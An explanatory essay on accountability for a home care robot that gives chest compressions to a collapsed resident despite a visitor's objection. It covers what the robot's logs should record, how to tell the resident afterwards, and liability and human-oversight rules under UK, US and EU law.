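After an operation goes wrong, investigators usually have to rely on people's memories and notes. An article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* describes a proposed "flight recorder" for surgery, which would combine the surgeon's hand movements, the paths of the instruments and the video from inside the patient. Surgical robots already produce these data. *Balancing Ethics and Innovation* (De Simone, Deeken and Catena, 2025) reports that the OR Black Box, which hospitals in Stanford and Toronto have used, records sound, video, vital signs and equipment data together.

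These recordings show what happened. The care robot's log also has to show why the robot thought it had permission:

| What to record | Example from the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Signals received | 14:02:00, resident on floor, no reply to her name; unknown adult says "Don't touch her." 14:02:20 to 14:02:30, no breathing seen or heard. |
| Identity estimates | Resident: face match, 97%. Speaker: no match on file. |
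| Basis of permission | No standing permission for compressions. No refusal on file, and the speaker hasn't produced one. Rule used: emergency exception. |
| Options considered | Wait for the operator, coach the speaker, or start compressions, with the estimated loss for each. |
| Human decisions | 14:02:45, ambulance call handler says to start. |
| Outcome | One pause of four seconds. Ambulance crew took over at 14:10. Suspected rib fracture. |

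The log should also include the software version and any sensor that wasn't working. The robot should write each entry as it acts, because an explanation composed afterwards by a language model may be plausible but have little to do with the calculation that moved the arms.

The log also needs to record decisions to do nothing. Otherwise, if a robot mistakes a dying woman for a sleeping one and does nothing, the company may never find out.

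A robot that records everything in someone's home is a serious intrusion. It could keep the last few minutes in memory and save them only when someone objects, or when it touches someone without a clear instruction or evaluates whether to. The OR Black Box, an operating-room recorder, removes identifying details so that staff can learn from the recordings without embarrassment. The care company can do the same for training, but it has to keep an original, because a blurred face and altered voice won't show who said "Don't touch her". An outside body should hold a copy, since the company may later use the log to defend itself.

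The company also has to keep the log long enough. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months is too short for a resident who spends most of that time in hospital, and people often have years to bring an injury claim.

### What to tell the person afterwards

The American research rule is a good model here, although it doesn't apply to ordinary care. Researchers must tell the patient about the trial as soon as feasible. If she is still incapacitated, they must tell her representative or, failing that, a family member, and then tell her if she recovers. They must explain that she can leave the trial without losing any benefits she is entitled to. If she dies before they reach anyone, they must still tell her representative or family if feasible.

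British law also expects doctors to explain things after treatment. Pruski cites *Gallardo v Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust*, in which the judge warned that a doctor who communicates badly may lose the patient's trust. Data-protection law adds a right to meaningful information about the logic behind solely automated decisions. A general description of how the system works may satisfy that right, but the resident will want to know what happened to her.

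A nurse could tell her, "On Tuesday the robot found you on the kitchen floor and couldn't tell that you were breathing. The ambulance service told it to press on your chest, and it did that for about seven minutes. A visitor had told it not to touch you, but couldn't show it a refusal. You have a cracked rib. We've kept the recording, and you can watch it or ask someone to watch it for you. Would you want the robot to do the same again?"

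The last question matters because her answer can become a standing permission or a refusal. The company should also tell her about smaller intrusions, such as a search of her handbag, even if they did no damage. And it should tell her if the robot failed to help when it should have, because she would probably never find out otherwise.

### Who answers for a wrong act

According to De Simone and colleagues, malpractice law assumes that a human made the decision, and automated decisions make it harder to say who is responsible. The Counsel article is more optimistic. It argues that the existing British law of negligence and defective products should provide adequate redress, and that the robot's own data can help to identify the right defendant. Both points are fair. Most failures will have a familiar human cause, and the log will often reveal it:

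| What went wrong | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The operator told the robot to continue after the resident woke up | The operator, and the operator's employer |
| A nurse recorded a refusal of resuscitation as consent | The nurse, and the nurse's employer |
| The care company or hospital never trained anyone to take over from the robot | The company or hospital |
| A software fault kept the robot's hands on her chest | The manufacturer |
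| The robot worked as designed, but she had a refusal that nobody could have found | Possibly nobody |

In the last case, the care company may still face a claim for battery. Its defence would depend on who can rely on the emergency exception when a machine acts, which is unsettled.

**United Kingdom.** Someone injured by carelessness can sue for negligence, and an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product liable even if it was careful. The Counsel article, written after January 2022, reports no cases in its jurisdiction on civil liability for robotic surgery, but discusses the inquest into the death of Stephen Pettitt, who died in 2015 after robot-assisted heart surgery, the first operation of its kind in the UK. The surgeon had practised only on a simulator, had observed four relevant robotic operations,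 and had arranged much of the procedure himself with little oversight. An inquest doesn't decide civil liability, but these facts raise questions about the hospital's responsibility as well as the surgeon's.

The article also describes Britain's insurance scheme for driverless cars and raises the possibility of a similar one for healthcare robots. Under the British scheme, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would suit care robots well, because a resident with a cracked rib shouldn't have to work out whether the camera, the software or the nurse's data entry caused the injury.

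In the United States, state law governs most claims, so the rules vary by state. Patients can generally sue clinicians and hospitals for negligence, and manufacturers for defective designs, manufacturing faults or inadequate warnings. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices approved through the FDA's strictest process. A resident injured by such a device might have a claim only against the people who used it.

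The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects they introduce in later updates. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

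The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property. If a robot washes a resident's hair against her will without causing such harm, she cannot claim compensation under the directive. She would have to rely on national law, and her claim would usually be against the care company.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, ignore or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

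The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. On a natural reading, the care robot could start compressions before its operator answers, as long as the operator can step in. Oversight would still be inadequate if one operator watched 200 houses and took five minutes to answer, or had no power to stop the robot.

These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The 2028 date would normally apply to a care robot that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification. Approvers need not wait until then to ask who is monitoring the robot.

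### Whether rescuer-protection laws cover machines

American states have "Good Samaritan" laws that protect people who help in an emergency from being sued for ordinary mistakes. The details differ, but the laws typically protect a person who acts in good faith, without payment and without an existing duty to help. A robot isn't a person under these laws. The care company might count as one, but it usually wouldn't be protected because it charges for care and has duties to its residents.

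The law on public defibrillators is a closer match. The federal Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000 can protect both the person who uses a defibrillator and the organisation that acquired it. The organisation can lose this protection if, for example, its failure to maintain the device properly contributed to the harm. The act doesn't cover chest compressions by a robot, but a legislature could copy its structure to protect companies that pass the required tests, maintain their robots and keep full logs.

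In England and Wales, the Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 requires courts to consider whether someone was acting heroically in an emergency. It doesn't give anyone immunity, and applying it to a company's software would be strange. The EU has no general rescuer-protection law, so a rescuer's liability depends on national rules such as Germany's, which reduce it when the danger is urgent.

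Companies also need the protection of Good Samaritan laws less than volunteers do, because they can buy insurance, whereas a passer-by who fears a lawsuit may not help at all. If the robot coaches the stranger through chest compressions instead of doing them itself, a Good Samaritan law may well protect the stranger, but the company could still be liable for bad instructions.
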